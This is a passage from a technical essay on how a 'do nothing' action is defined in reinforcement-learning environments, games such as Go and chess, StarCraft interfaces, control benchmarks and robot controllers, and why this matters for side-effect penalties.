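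Measuring the positions of the stick could give the program a substitute for a body. In Farebrother and Castro's CALE, with the threshold at 0.5, the positions that count as up fill about 20% of the stick's circular range by area. But the agent chooses the stick's lean and angle separately. If equal ranges of each get equal weight, the share falls to about 12%, because positions near the centre, which don't count as up, get more weight.

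The share of the options that lead to drowning therefore varies widely:

| Options considered | Share that leads to drowning |
| --- | --- |
| 18 actions, at the last useful frame | 67% |
| The same on the sea floor, with duplicates merged | 50% |
| Stick positions, measured by area | 80% |
| Stick positions, measured by lean and angle | 88% |
| Sequences of actions over a full tank, from just below the surface | at most about 15% |

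The same difficulty affects human bodies. Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, considers a person who can move along the ground in any direction, up to some top speed. The possible velocities form a disc. Velocities above half the top speed fill three quarters of the disc, since a disc with half the radius has a quarter of the area. Moving fast then counts as the negative option, the kind associated with allowing, and moving slowly or staying still counts as the positive one. Pruss thinks this is clearly wrong.

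Even if Bennett replies that three quarters of the disc isn't nearly all of it, the velocities above a tenth of the top speed fill 99%, which surely is. He might accept that moving faster than a tenth of the top speed is negative, as he already accepts that "he moves" is negative and "he does not move" is positive. It is harder for him to explain why area is the right measure. If speed and direction count separately, as lean and angle did for the joystick, the velocities above half the top speed make up half of the possibilities, not three quarters. Bennett holds that space and time provide an agreed, objective measure of how specific a movement is, but both of these measures use only space and time, and they give different answers.

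Bennett regards the measure as the weakest part of his theory. He tried making the space that an option takes up depend on how probable or how difficult it is, but could not get either idea to work. He also considered measuring something closer to what people care about. Suppose a village needs money, and a man could either fail to give it a thousand dollars or tell his accountant to cancel a gift of that amount. Cancelling takes a specific movement, so it counts as "making" under Bennett's test, although one might think that both are just ways of not giving. Both would be classified the same way if we measured what the man could do with his money instead of how he could move. Bennett finds this natural but can't see how to generalise it. In Seaquest, we could similarly measure what the submarine can do and ignore the joystick, but someone would still have to decide whether rising, sinking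 and staying level are three equal options, or whether rising is one option and not rising is the other.

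## The "stay" move in gridworlds

A gridworld is an environment made of square cells, like a chessboard, in which the agent moves from cell to cell. It has no spring-loaded joystick, so its designer must decide whether the agent can stand still.

### Four moves and no way to wait

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a set of environments, on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells, for testing whether agents behave safely. The agent had four actions, which were to move left, right, up or down. It stayed put only if a wall or another impassable object blocked its way.

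Leike and colleagues write that an agent that does nothing is safe in their environments. They also call the "inaction" baseline, which some earlier proposals used to measure side effects, intuitive and easy to specify. But an agent in the middle of an empty room couldn't do nothing, because all four of its actions would move it. They seem to have used "inaction" to mean that the agent was never deployed, which doesn't require a do-nothing action.

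The changelog for the official code, DeepMind's *ai_safety_gridworlds*, confirms that the no-op came later. It lists optional no-ops under version 1.3, dated 30 April 2019, for only two environments. In one, the agent should reach a goal without pushing a box into a corner, and in the other, a conveyor belt carries an object across the room. Both test for side effects. DeepMind probably added the no-op because some methods of avoiding side effects, such as the one by Krakovna and her co-authors, need it as a point of comparison. In the conveyor belt environment it is off by default, and the project's README still lists only the four moves.

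The belt moves the object one cell to the right after each of the agent's actions, so an untouched object reaches the end after four actions. In one version, the object is a vase that breaks at the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off in time. In another, the object is a sushi dish that a person eats at the end, and the agent should leave it alone. An agent that chooses the no-op four times loses the vase but behaves correctly with the sushi.

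People can also play these games on a keyboard, but no key sends the no-op. According to a comment in the code, the program would send a no-op after a short delay if there were one, but "we don't have a noop". Because the belt advances only after an action, the game pauses when the player presses nothing, and the vase stays whole. An Atari game, by contrast, keeps reading the joystick and keeps running when the player does nothing.

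### Walking into a wall

Without a no-op, an agent can wait only by walking into an obstacle. In the top row of a room, "up" is an identity transition that leaves the agent where it is, but one row lower the same action moves it. Under the rule "take the action that leaves the state unchanged", an agent in an otherwise empty room has two choices in a corner, one along a wall and none in the middle.

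DeepMind's programmers used these bumps whenever they needed an agent to stand still. The code for one environment, a boat race around a small circular track, includes two tests named "stationary". In the first, the agent starts in a corner and chooses "up" and "left". In the second, it moves one cell along and then chooses "up" and "down", because "left" would now take it back to the corner.

The programmers did the same for an agent that someone has switched off. In this environment, the agent crosses a tile where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted, and an interrupted agent must stay on that tile until the episode ends. Since no action meant "stay", the programmers replaced whatever the agent chose with "up", and a wall above the tile keeps the agent in place. Their comment reads "yes, it's a hack". If the space above the tile were open, the interrupted agent would move off the tile.

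A bump can also change the gridworld without moving the agent. In an environment with rocks and diamonds, which DeepMind added in August 2019, the agent flips a switch by walking onto it. The code flips the switch again at every step the agent stays there, unless the action is the no-op. An agent that stood on the switch and pushed against a wall would therefore flip it again, whereas the no-op, if the agent had one, would leave it unchanged.

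### Standing still in the Game of Life

In a room with only walls and a box, nothing changes while the agent stands still. SafeLife is very different. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, based it on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At each step, all the cells change at once according to two rules:

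- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.
- A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

According to the README of *SafeLife*, the agent has nine actions: moving in four directions, creating or destroying a live cell next to it in four directions, and doing nothing. When the agent does nothing, it stays in place while the rest of the board keeps changing, possibly a great deal. The agent also stays in place when it creates or destroys a cell, so staying in place isn't enough to identify the do-nothing action.

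An idle agent also affects the board. By default, it freezes the eight cells around it, so that they neither die nor come to life. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that without this freezing, a single new cell would die for lack of neighbours before the agent could place another. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) test AUP with an assumed no-op as ∅. They point out that the agent can disturb a pattern just by approaching it.

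Take three live cells in a horizontal row on an otherwise empty board. Under Conway's rules, the two outer cells die at the next step, while the cells directly above and below the middle one come to life. The row becomes a column, then a row again, and so on forever. Now suppose that the agent is two cells above the middle of the row and does nothing:

1. The agent touches none of the live cells, but it freezes the cell between itself and the row, which therefore stays dead.
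2. The outer cells die and the cell below the middle one comes to life as usual, which leaves two live cells.
3. Each of these has only one live neighbour, so both die at the next step.

The idle agent has destroyed a pattern that would have lasted forever without it. Doing nothing in SafeLife is therefore different from being absent, and this could affect how researchers measure side effects. Wainwright and Eckersley measure them by comparing the board with a copy of the starting board that runs without any agent actions. Suppose the agent starts next to the row of three cells. If the copy still contains the idle agent, the row dies there too, so its loss is not a side effect. If the copy leaves out the agent, the row survives there, so its loss counts as a side effect even if the agent only ever chose the no-op.

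Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*, a benchmark page from the organisation where Wainwright and Eckersley worked, gives a score designed so that an agent that doesn't act gets zero:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects.

Here the reward is the fraction of the available reward the agent obtains, the length is the number of steps, up to 1,000, and the side effects are the proportion of existing patterns the agent disrupts. An idle agent obtains no reward, uses all 1,000 steps and should disrupt nothing. But some levels contain spawners, which create live cells at random, so two runs of the same board don't match exactly, and even a perfect agent may show side effects of up to about 0.03. An idle agent could therefore score as low as −6 on those levels.

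An agent has to take many actions to keep the board unchanged. Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On boards with spawners, such an agent would destroy the spawners to stop them from creating new patterns.

### A belt that carries the agent

In DeepMind's conveyor belt environment, the belt moves only the object, and an agent standing on the belt stays in place. The following example, which is this reference's own, imagines a belt that carries the agent too.

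Six cells form a ring, and a belt running around it carries the agent one cell forward per step. The agent can walk back, stand or walk forward. Walking back cancels the belt's motion, so the agent stays in the same cell. Standing takes it one cell forward, and walking forward takes it two.

In another ring of six cells, the floor doesn't move, and the agent can stay, move forward one cell or move forward two cells.

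| Cells moved forward | Action on the belt | Action on the still ring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | walk back | stay |
| 1 | stand | one step |
| 2 | walk forward | two steps |

If the agent is in cell 4, the three actions take it to cells 4, 5 and 6 on either ring. The same goes for every other cell, so the two rings have the same transition table. But doing nothing moves the agent one cell on the belt and leaves it in place on the still ring. A rule that uses only the transition table must pick the same row as the do-nothing action for both rings, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

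The two water tanks raised a similar problem, but a symmetry there also made "off" and "high" indistinguishable when the tank was half full. On the ring, a rule can distinguish all three actions. "Take the action that leaves the agent's cell unchanged" selects the first row of the table, and "take the middle one of the three moves" selects the second. The transitions show which move is the middle one, because a single action can take the agent from the nearest of the three possible cells to the middle one, or from the middle one to the furthest, but no single action can reverse either step.

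Both rules pass the test for a dynamics-fixed null action, but they give different answers. The unchanged-cell rule is right on the still ring, but on the belt it selects walking against the belt. The middle-move rule is right on the belt, but on the still ring it selects taking a step. Someone who had to guess might prefer the middle-move rule, because the agent on the belt can walk both forward and back, like most animals that can walk forward. The agent on the still ring can only go forward, but most bicycles have the same limit.

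The reward could settle whether "stay" is a natural do-nothing action if it penalized moving more than staying. The default reward in Leike and colleagues' gridworlds is −1 per step whatever the agent does, so it doesn't distinguish the two. A designer who penalized effort would be adding that distinction by hand, much as modellers do when they specify the passive dynamics of a linearly solvable process.

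The designer's description of the agent's position also matters. Suppose the designer paints the numbers 1 to 6 on the belt and records the number under the agent's feet instead of the agent's cell. Standing now leaves the state unchanged, while walking back or forward changes it by one. This is not a relabelling of the cells, because the belt moves a different number into each cell at every step. But the designer may not be free to choose this description. If one of the cells contains an exit, the painted number alone won't show whether the agent has reached it, so the state would also have to include how far the belt has turned.

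### Other objects on the belt

One could object that the ring is unrealistically bare, and that more objects in the state would make the drift obvious. Suppose the ring also holds a box, in its own lane so that the agent can't push it. On the belt, the box moves forward one cell each step, whatever the agent does, while on the still ring it stays where it is. The two transition tables then differ, and the rule "keep the same distance from the box" correctly picks standing on the belt and staying on the still ring.

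I think this is a good reply, but it assumes that the box moves because the belt carries it. If we replace the box on the still ring with a toy car that drives forward one cell per step, the transition table is the same as for the box on the belt. The rule therefore picks taking one step, and an agent that walks to keep up with the car would count as doing nothing. Adding more boxes makes a belt more likely, because ten separate cars are unlikely to all drive at the same speed, though the ten wagons of a toy train would.

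The rule fails in DeepMind's conveyor belt environment, where the belt moves the vase but not the agent. If the agent is on the belt some way behind the vase, the rule picks "right" instead of the no-op. In SafeLife, the rule gives no clear answer because some patterns stay in place while others, such as gliders, travel across the board.

A lever that stops the belt would provide better evidence. When the belt is off, the boxes stand still, and the agent's three actions move it one cell back, not at all, or one cell forward. Everything on the ring has lost one cell of forward motion per step, as one would expect if a belt had stopped. A programmer could produce the same transition table on a still ring, with a lever that stops a set of toy cars and also shifts each of the agent's moves back by one cell, but that would be a strange design. A rich enough state can therefore make it very likely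 that the floor is moving, but this conclusion depends on an assumption outside the table about which explanations are plausible.

### Why "left" can't be the null action

For some environments, one can show that no rule of this kind selects a particular action, whatever one assumes about belts and boxes. CartPole illustrated this for a single state, with the pole upright and the cart in the centre. A more general version of the argument applies to gridworlds, because they usually have one list of actions for all cells, and the null action is one entry in that list.

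Suppose a symmetry maps each state s to f(s) and each action a to g(a), with the same g in every state, and g maps the null action ∅ to a different action b. Then no rule that ignores names can select ∅ as the null action for the whole environment, for the same reason as in CartPole. Renaming the states and actions by the symmetry leaves the table unchanged, so the rule would select ∅ again, but it would also have to select b, which is the new name for ∅.

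Take a corridor of five cells with a wall at each end. If the only actions are "left" and "right", the first two columns below give the transition table:

| Cell now | left | right | stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Reflecting the corridor swaps cell 1 with cell 5, cell 2 with cell 4, and "left" with "right". The transitions stay the same, so neither action can be a dynamics-fixed null action for the whole corridor. The argument doesn't require a middle cell that the reflection leaves in place, so it also works for a corridor of four cells.

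As with the leaning pole, a rule may still pick different actions in different cells, such as "walk towards the nearer wall" in the corridor of four. But an agent that follows this rule ends up pushing against a wall, which few people would call doing nothing.

The argument also fails if something breaks the symmetry. If cell 5 is an exit that ends the episode, a rule can select "left" as the action that leads away from the exit. But adding the exit doesn't make walking left any more like doing nothing. A symmetry can rule out a null action, but its absence doesn't provide a good candidate.

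Some agents have to work without informative action names. ARC Prize's *Execute simple action 3*, a page of instructions for programs that play its games, explains that the effect of action 3 depends on the game and might be "move left" or "select option C". In a symmetric corridor, such an agent could discover that two numbered actions are opposites, but not which one the designer thinks of as "left".

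The last column of the table adds "stay" to the corridor. The reflection turns "stay" into itself, so the argument no longer rules it out. The simple rule "take the action that leaves the state unchanged in every cell" also selects it, since "left" does this only in cell 1 and "right" only in cell 5. "Stay" is therefore a dynamics-fixed null action for the corridor as a whole. In the end cells, a bump has the same effect as "stay", so a rule applied to one cell at a time could not choose between them, but this hardly matters, as with the raised and centred joystick in Phoenix.

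The symmetry argument is also useful in SafeLife, where the board usually changes even when the agent does nothing. Rotating a square board by 90 degrees turns each of the four moves into a different move, and each of the four actions that create or destroy a cell into a different one of those four. The argument therefore rules out eight of the nine actions and leaves only "do nothing".

Even in the corridor, "stay" need not be what an idle agent does. Suppose the floor slides one cell to the right at every step, and the agent can stand, walk left or run left at twice the speed. Standing moves it one cell to the right, walking keeps it in place and running moves it one cell to the left, unless a wall stops it. The transition table is the same as before, but the action in the "stay" column is now walking against the floor. Under both the unchanged-cell rule and the middle-move rule, this walking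 would wrongly count as doing nothing. Hardly anyone would guess this setup from the table, because it requires an agent that can walk in only one direction.

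## Passing in Go, chess and StarCraft

A gridworld's designer can add or leave out a "stay" move. In Go and chess, the rules settle whether a player may skip a turn, which Go allows and chess forbids.

### Two passes end a game of Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the empty points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones never move, but a player can remove enemy stones by surrounding them. A player may pass instead of placing a stone. Under Tromp and Taylor's short rules in *The game of Go*, a pass carries no penalty, and the game ends after two passes in a row.

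A Go program has 362 actions, one for each of the 361 points and one for the pass. The pass is dynamics-fixed because it is the only action that is legal in every position. A move at any point is illegal when that point is occupied. Symmetry alone would not single out the pass, because rotating the board by 90 degrees leaves two actions unchanged, the pass and the move at the centre point.

A pass in Go leaves the stones unchanged but still changes the game state. The turn goes to the opponent, who can now end the game by passing too, so the state has to include whether the last turn was a pass.

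A player who sits idle at the board hasn't passed, and in a tournament their clock keeps running. In the Nihon Ki-in's *Japanese Rules of Go* (1989), a pass is a declaration that the game may stop.

A game of Go needs some way to end. *The Rules of Alternate Play and the End of the Game* discusses whether moving is a right or a duty, using a finished game that Black should win. If nobody could pass, White could insist on playing on until Black lost every stone. A group of stones is safe once it surrounds two separate empty points, since the opponent can't legally fill either while the other is open. But a player who must move and has nowhere else to play has to fill one of these points, and the opponent can then capture the whole group by playing on the other.

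### What a pass costs

Of the six rule sets in the online table *go rules comparison matrix*, only those of the American Go Association (AGA) make a player give something up to pass. The *Official AGA Rules of Go* (1991) require a player who passes to hand the opponent a stone, which counts as a prisoner, like a captured stone.

This looks like a fine for doing nothing, but whether it is one depends on what else the player could do. There are two ways to count the score. Territory counting gives a player one point for each empty point they surround and deducts one for each of their stones that the opponent holds. Area counting gives one point for each surrounded point and each living stone on the board, and ignores prisoners. Suppose a player has no useful moves left, and can either pass or place a needless stone inside their own territory:

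| Rules | Effect of a pass on own score | Effect of a needless stone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese (territory) | 0 | −1 |
| AGA, counting territory | −1 | −1 |
| AGA, counting area | 0 | 0 |
| Tromp and Taylor (area) | 0 | 0 |

Passing is better than playing a needless stone only under the Japanese rules. Under the AGA rules, the two are equally good whichever way the players count. The pass stone only removes an advantage that passing would otherwise have.

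The pass stone also makes the two methods of counting agree. At the end of the game, every stone that a player has used is either alive on the board or in the opponent's hands. With pass stones, each turn uses exactly one stone, so

territory score = area score − number of turns taken.

The AGA rules require White to move last, so both players take the same number of turns. The subtraction then cancels out, and the winning margin is the same either way. If White passes and Black passes next, White has to pass again and hand over another stone. In the British Go Association's *American Go Association Rules*, the AGA's rules committee explains that the requirement guarantees passing never gains a player anything before the end of the game. Without it, players could get into "pass fights" over who moves last.

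A pass can also earn points. The Go program KataGo supports an optional rule called the "button", which gives half a point to the first player who passes. That first pass doesn't count towards the two that end the game.

A "pass" can even be an action that affects the board. In a shape called a ko, the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever, so the rules forbid recapturing immediately. Under Japanese rules, when players work out which stones are alive after the game has stopped, a player may recapture only after passing "for that particular ko capture". This pass lifts the ban on recapturing at one place on the board. KataGo (2021), the current version of the program's rules, makes it a separate action with a different name because it has so little in common with an ordinary pass.

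### Zugzwang

In some Go positions, called seki, whoever fills one of the last empty points between two groups will lose stones. Both players leave these points alone and pass when they have no useful move elsewhere. Chess has similar standoffs but no pass, so one of the players has to give way. A player who would rather pass because any move makes their position worse is in zugzwang, German for "compulsion to move".

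The following position has only four pieces, all in the middle of the board. Chess players identify squares by a letter for the column and a number for the row. White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down.

| | d | e | f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **5** | | black pawn | white king |
| **4** | black king | white pawn | |

The pawns block each other, so only the kings can move. Each king protects its own pawn and attacks the other one. If it is White's turn, the white king has to step away and can no longer protect the pawn on e4. The black king takes that pawn and can then escort its own pawn to the far end of the board, where it becomes a queen. The same happens in reverse if it is Black's turn, so whoever has to move loses. Either player would win if they could pass.

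If a chess player refuses to move, it stays their turn and they lose when their time runs out. Idling has a consequence, as in the games where waiting is fatal, but here it comes from the clock rather than anything on the board.

### The null move in chess programs

Chess doesn't allow passing, but most strong chess programs simulate it. They look ahead by trying moves and successive replies, and most of this work goes into positions that turn out not to matter. The null-move heuristic lets a program skip much of it. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) states the assumption behind the heuristic, that the best legal move is always better than doing nothing. Under this assumption, a side that is doing well even after skipping a turn must be doing at least as well after its best move.

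During the search, the program keeps an upper bound, β. If a position is worth β or more to the side to move, the opponent already has a better option earlier in the game and won't allow the position to arise. The program can then stop examining it. At each position, it proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It checks that the side to move is not in check, since skipping a turn would then leave the king open to capture. It also checks that the previous move wasn't a null move, because two in a row would just restore the original position.
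2. It leaves all the pieces where they are and gives the turn to the opponent.
3. It searches the result less deeply than usual. If it has 10 turns left to look ahead, it would search 9 more after an ordinary move, but after a null move it typically searches only 7.
4. If the value is still at least β, the program stops and returns this value without trying a single real move.
5. Otherwise it takes back the null move and searches the real moves as usual.

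Null-move pruning fails in the position with four pieces. Suppose it is White's turn and β is 0, the value of a draw. When the program skips White's turn, Black must give up a pawn, so the program scores the position as winning for White without searching White's real moves, all of which lose. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu explain that the null move's value is an upper bound in zugzwang, though the program treats it as a lower bound. Programs therefore usually avoid null moves in endgames where a side has only a king and pawns.

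David-Tabibi and Netanyahu proposed a check on the shortcut. When the null-move result would let their program stop, it still searches the real moves, one turn less deeply. If none of them reaches β, the position must be a zugzwang, and the program searches it again at full depth. On 138 test problems, looking 10 turns ahead, their program examined 23% fewer positions than a standard version and solved 71 problems, compared with 66. It scored 68.5 points in 100 games against the standard version.

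That experiment compares two kinds of null move. In the forum post *value of LMR and null-move*, Hyatt reports testing his program Crafty with and without null moves. Each version played 30,000 games per run. Crafty's rating was about 2,704 with null moves and 2,642 without them, which corresponds to scoring about 59% in games between the two. When Hyatt also switched off late-move reductions, another way of saving work, null moves added about 130 points. The two methods save some of the same work, so each matters more when the other is missing.

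Zugzwang seems to do programs little harm in practice. According to the forum thread *Interesting null-move test*, removing Crafty's restriction on null moves in endgames changed its rating by only about 2 points. In another thread, *verified null move*, a programmer reports that adding a verification search only ever made a program weaker, contrary to what David-Tabibi and Netanyahu found with theirs. Stockfish, a leading chess program, still uses the shortcut. A July 2026 change made it search null moves even less deeply when the side to move is far ahead (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819*, 2026).

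The null move in chess is not a legal move, so a rule that picks from the list of actions cannot select it. Programmers have to construct it from the state by keeping the pieces where they are and changing whose turn it is. It can still serve as a point of comparison.

### "Stop" and "no-op" in StarCraft

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. A unit, such as a soldier, keeps carrying out its last order until it finishes or receives a new one, so a player doesn't stop the army by doing nothing.

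PySC2, DeepMind's interface to StarCraft II, imitates what a human player can do. The paper that introduced it, *StarCraft II* (2017), describes about 300 types of action, such as moving the selected unit to a point on the screen. PySC2's no-op sends no order, so workers keep mining and soldiers keep marching.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC, 2019) uses the same game to test teams of agents, each of which controls one unit in a battle. The available actions include moving, attacking a particular enemy, "stop" and "no-op". *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which follows SMAC's settings, explains that only dead units can take the no-op, and they can take no other action. The no-op is a placeholder that lets every agent submit an action at each step, even after its unit has died.

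The nearest thing to doing nothing for a living unit is "stop", which *StarCraft+* (2025), a related benchmark, describes as choosing to maintain the unit's current state. In the ordinary game, however, "stop" is an order that cancels whatever the unit was doing. A stopped soldier stands still but will still shoot at enemies that come within range, without being told to. SMAC's settings switch off automatic responses to enemy fire, so a stopped unit there can stand and be shot without firing back. For a soldier who is marching towards an enemy base, the candidates for doing nothing differ as follows:

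| Command | What the soldier does |
| --- | --- |
| no-op in PySC2 | keeps marching |
| "stop" in the ordinary game | halts, and shoots at enemies within range |
| "stop" in SMAC | halts, and doesn't respond to enemy fire |
| no-op in SMAC | not available until the soldier is dead |

If an impact penalty used PySC2's no-op as ∅, an attack already under way would count as the normal course of events, and calling it off would count as an effect of the agent. If the penalty used "stop" as ∅, letting the attack continue would count as the effect. SMAC's no-op couldn't serve as ∅ for a living unit, because living units can't take that action and it therefore has no Q-value for them.

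*Two-Bridge* (2026), a StarCraft II benchmark, gives each living unit a no-op that is always available, movement in eight directions, and an attack on each of up to five enemies, but no "stop" action. If no unit receives a valid command, the environment sends PySC2's no-op to the game.

### A convention for rule-makers and a fact for players

Rules can also turn a failed action into a null one, as Two-Bridge does with invalid commands. Under the AGA's rules, a Go player who makes an illegal move must take it back and hand over a pass stone, and the turn counts as a pass. Under the Japanese rules, a player who makes an illegal move immediately loses the game. In DeepMind's interface, choosing an unavailable action is an error.

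Designating a different action as the do-nothing action doesn't change a gridworld, but the rules of Go use the pass to specify how the game ends. If they gave that role to placing a stone on the centre point, Go would be a different game. A programmer who writes a Go environment therefore can't choose freely what counts as a pass, and for an agent learning to play, the pass is as fixed as the size of the board.

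Everything in Go is conventional in this sense, since people also chose the size of the board and the rules of capture. But the pass isn't arbitrary in the way that a label is. Although the AGA's committee could choose what a player gives up by passing, anyone who passes under its rules has to hand the opponent a stone.

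## Zero commands in robots, simulated machines and power grids

Motors have no rules that define doing nothing, as Go's rules define passing, so programmers usually represent it with a zero. The zero can be an action's position in a list or the size of a command, such as a force of 0 newtons, and the action at position 0 isn't always the one with a command of size 0.

### CartPole, Mountain Car and Lunar Lander

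Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's library of test environments, includes three small control tasks that many people use to try out a learning algorithm. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* and Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* list these actions:

| Number | CartPole | Mountain Car | Lunar Lander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | push left | accelerate left | do nothing |
| 1 | push right | don't accelerate | fire left engine |
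| 2 | | accelerate right | fire main engine |
| 3 | | | fire right engine |

An agent in CartPole has to push the cart at every step, although the physics doesn't require it. In Gym's *Inverted Pendulum*, a version of the same task, the agent chooses a force between −3 and 3, so it can choose zero. Some researchers have added a third action to CartPole to separate an agent's own effects from the rest of the motion.

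In Mountain Car, a weak engine has to get a car out of a valley. At each step, the car's velocity changes as follows, where x is its position:

new velocity = velocity + 0.001 · (action − 1) − 0.0025 · cos(3x).

Subtracting 1 turns the actions 0, 1 and 2 into pushes of −1, 0 and +1. The last term is gravity, which acts whatever the agent does. If the car is at rest at the bottom of the valley, near x = −0.52, "don't accelerate" leaves it there. If it is at rest on the right-hand slope, at about −0.39, gravity changes its velocity by −0.001 per step, and "accelerate right" cancels this and keeps the car still. At about −0.66, on the other slope, "accelerate left" keeps it still. The rule "take the action that leaves the state unchanged" therefore gives a different action at each of these three positions.

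In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the agent chooses any number from −1 to 1, where 0.0 is the null action and 1 is full acceleration to the right. A programmer who moved code from the discrete version and kept 1 as the null action would accelerate the car fully to the right when they meant to do nothing.

Assuming that action 0 is null causes similar trouble. Suppose someone applies the Atari practice of starting each episode with up to 30 no-ops. In Mountain Car, 30 repetitions of action 0 take a car that starts at rest at −0.5 to about −0.8, well up the left-hand slope. With the real null action, it would stay within 0.05 of its starting point. In CartPole, an episode ends when the pole tips past 12 degrees, which takes about ten pushes in the same direction, so most episodes would end before the agent had chosen an action. An impact penalty that used action 0 as its baseline would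 compare each of the agent's actions with a push to the left.

*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*, from the software library Stable-Baselines3, and a similar file in the garage library stop with an error unless action 0 is named "NOOP". They check only the name, so they would accept an environment whose designer had given that name to an action that pushes something.

Lunar Lander does have its null action at position 0, and that action is also the only one with no fuel penalty. The reward drops by 0.3 points for each frame the main engine fires and by 0.03 for each frame a side engine fires.

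In the continuous version of Lunar Lander, the agent sends two numbers between −1 and 1, one for the main engine and one for the side engines. The side engines stay off if their number is between −0.5 and 0.5. The main engine is off below 0 and runs at 50% to 100% of its power from 0 to 1. A command of two zeros is therefore in the middle of the side engines' do-nothing region but on the edge of the main engine's. Someone had to decide where these regions end, as with the threshold in the CALE.

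Users of an environment often rewrite its action list as well. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) surveys how researchers and competition entrants do this in video games. They commonly replace a continuous control, such as camera rotation, with a choice of negative, zero or positive. In a Minecraft competition, some entrants kept the "attack" button always on because this helped their agents learn to gather resources. With that change, an agent that pressed nothing else would still attack.

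### What a zero command does to a robot arm

A program that steers a robot arm usually doesn't drive the motors directly. It sends commands to a lower-level controller, which converts them into torques, or twisting forces, at the joints. A command consisting only of zeros has a different effect under each of the common types of controller:

- Under torque control, the numbers are the torques themselves. The motors stop pushing and the arm sags under its own weight, unless friction in the gears holds it up.
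- Under absolute position control, the numbers are target angles. Every joint travels to the angle that someone marked as zero when calibrating the arm, which could mean a sweep across the table.
- Under relative position control, the numbers are changes in position. The arm holds still.

Under relative control, the effect of a zero command depends on what the controller adds each change to. If it adds the change to its previous target, a zero command keeps the target fixed. If it adds the change to the arm's measured position, a zero command resets the target to that position. An arm that hangs slightly below its target because of its weight can then creep downwards with each zero command.

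Some robots combine these types of control in one command. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (Chen, Brakel and colleagues, 2025) used an arm with a three-fingered hand, whose command has 18 numbers. Six give the velocity of the hand and twelve give the angles of the finger joints. Eighteen zeros would stop the hand but move the fingers to their zero angles. The model in *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) predicts each movement twice, once as a change and once as an absolute position. To keep the arm still, it has to output zeros for the change and the arm's current position for the absolute position.

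The gripper often needs separate treatment too. In LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, a command has seven numbers. According to *PhaseLoRA* (2026), the first six change the hand's position and rotation, and the last opens the gripper at −1 and closes it at +1. The helper code in *libero_utils.py* defines a "dummy/no-op action", used to let the simulation run while the robot does nothing, as six zeros followed by −1. This command leaves an open gripper open, but if the arm is holding a cup, it drops the cup. Doing nothing would then have to be six zeros followed by +1.

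### How a controller moves the zero

Many machines obey an equation of the form

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state, x′ is its rate of change, and u is the command to the motors. The function g gives the direction and strength of each command's push. If u is 0, only the drift f remains, which *Conjugate points of dynamic pairs and control systems* (2023) describes as the system's free motion with no controls. This makes u = 0 look like the natural way to do nothing.

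Now suppose the agent sends a command v to a lower-level controller, which sets u = a(x) + b(x)v. Here b is invertible, so every u corresponds to exactly one v. Substituting this into the equation gives

x′ = [f(x) + g(x)a(x)] + g(x)b(x)v.

If v is 0, the motion is now f + g·a. The controller's own contribution has become part of the drift.

A pendulum with a motor at its pivot shows the difference. Let θ be its angle from hanging straight down and ω its angular velocity. In units that make the pull of gravity 1, and without friction,

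θ′ = ω and ω′ = −sin θ + u.

With zero torque, the pendulum swings. A controller with gravity compensation adds a torque of sin θ, which cancels the weight. Then u = sin θ + v, so ω′ = v, and a zero command keeps the velocity constant. A pendulum at rest stays at whatever angle it has, even horizontal, and one that is turning goes round forever. Other controllers give further results:

| Controller | Torque u | What happens when v = 0 |
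| --- | --- | --- |
| none | v | swings freely |
| gravity compensation | sin θ + v | keeps its present velocity |
| velocity control | sin θ + 4(v − ω) | slows to a stop |
| absolute position control | sin θ + 4(v − θ) − 4ω | moves to θ = 0 and stays there |

All four have the form a(x) + b(x)v. Relative position control needs one more number in the state, because the controller has to store its last target.

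The controller changes which motion the agent gets by sending zero, but not which motions are available in each state. Suppose the motor can supply any torque from −2 to 2 and the pendulum is at rest in the horizontal position, where sin θ = 1. Its angular acceleration can then be anything from −3 to 1. Gravity compensation leaves this range unchanged, provided that v may take any value in it. The pendulum can fall freely (−1) or stay put (0) with either controller, but sending zero makes it fall without gravity compensation and stay put with it.

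This set does limit what a zero command could mean. If the motor could supply a torque of at most 0.5, the horizontal pendulum's acceleration would lie between −1.5 and −0.5, so it would fall whatever the agent sent, and gravity compensation would fail. No torque can alter the equation θ′ = ω, so a moving pendulum has no identity transition. *A short introduction to geometric control theory* (2024) calls a system drift-free when f is 0. A slow wheeled robot that takes wheel speeds as its commands is roughly drift-free, and a command of zero leaves it where it is.

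Someone who knew only that the horizontal pendulum's acceleration ranges from −3 to 1 might guess that the motor is off at the midpoint, −1. This is the same idea as picking the middle of three moves on the conveyor belt, and it is correct here because the motor can twist equally hard in both directions. The same guess would be wrong for Lunar Lander's main engine, which pushes in only one direction and is off at one end of its range.

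One could also define doing nothing as cutting the power. The pendulum would then swing freely again under any of the controllers in the table. But many industrial arms have brakes that clamp the joints when the power fails, so they would hold still.

### Pauses in robot demonstrations

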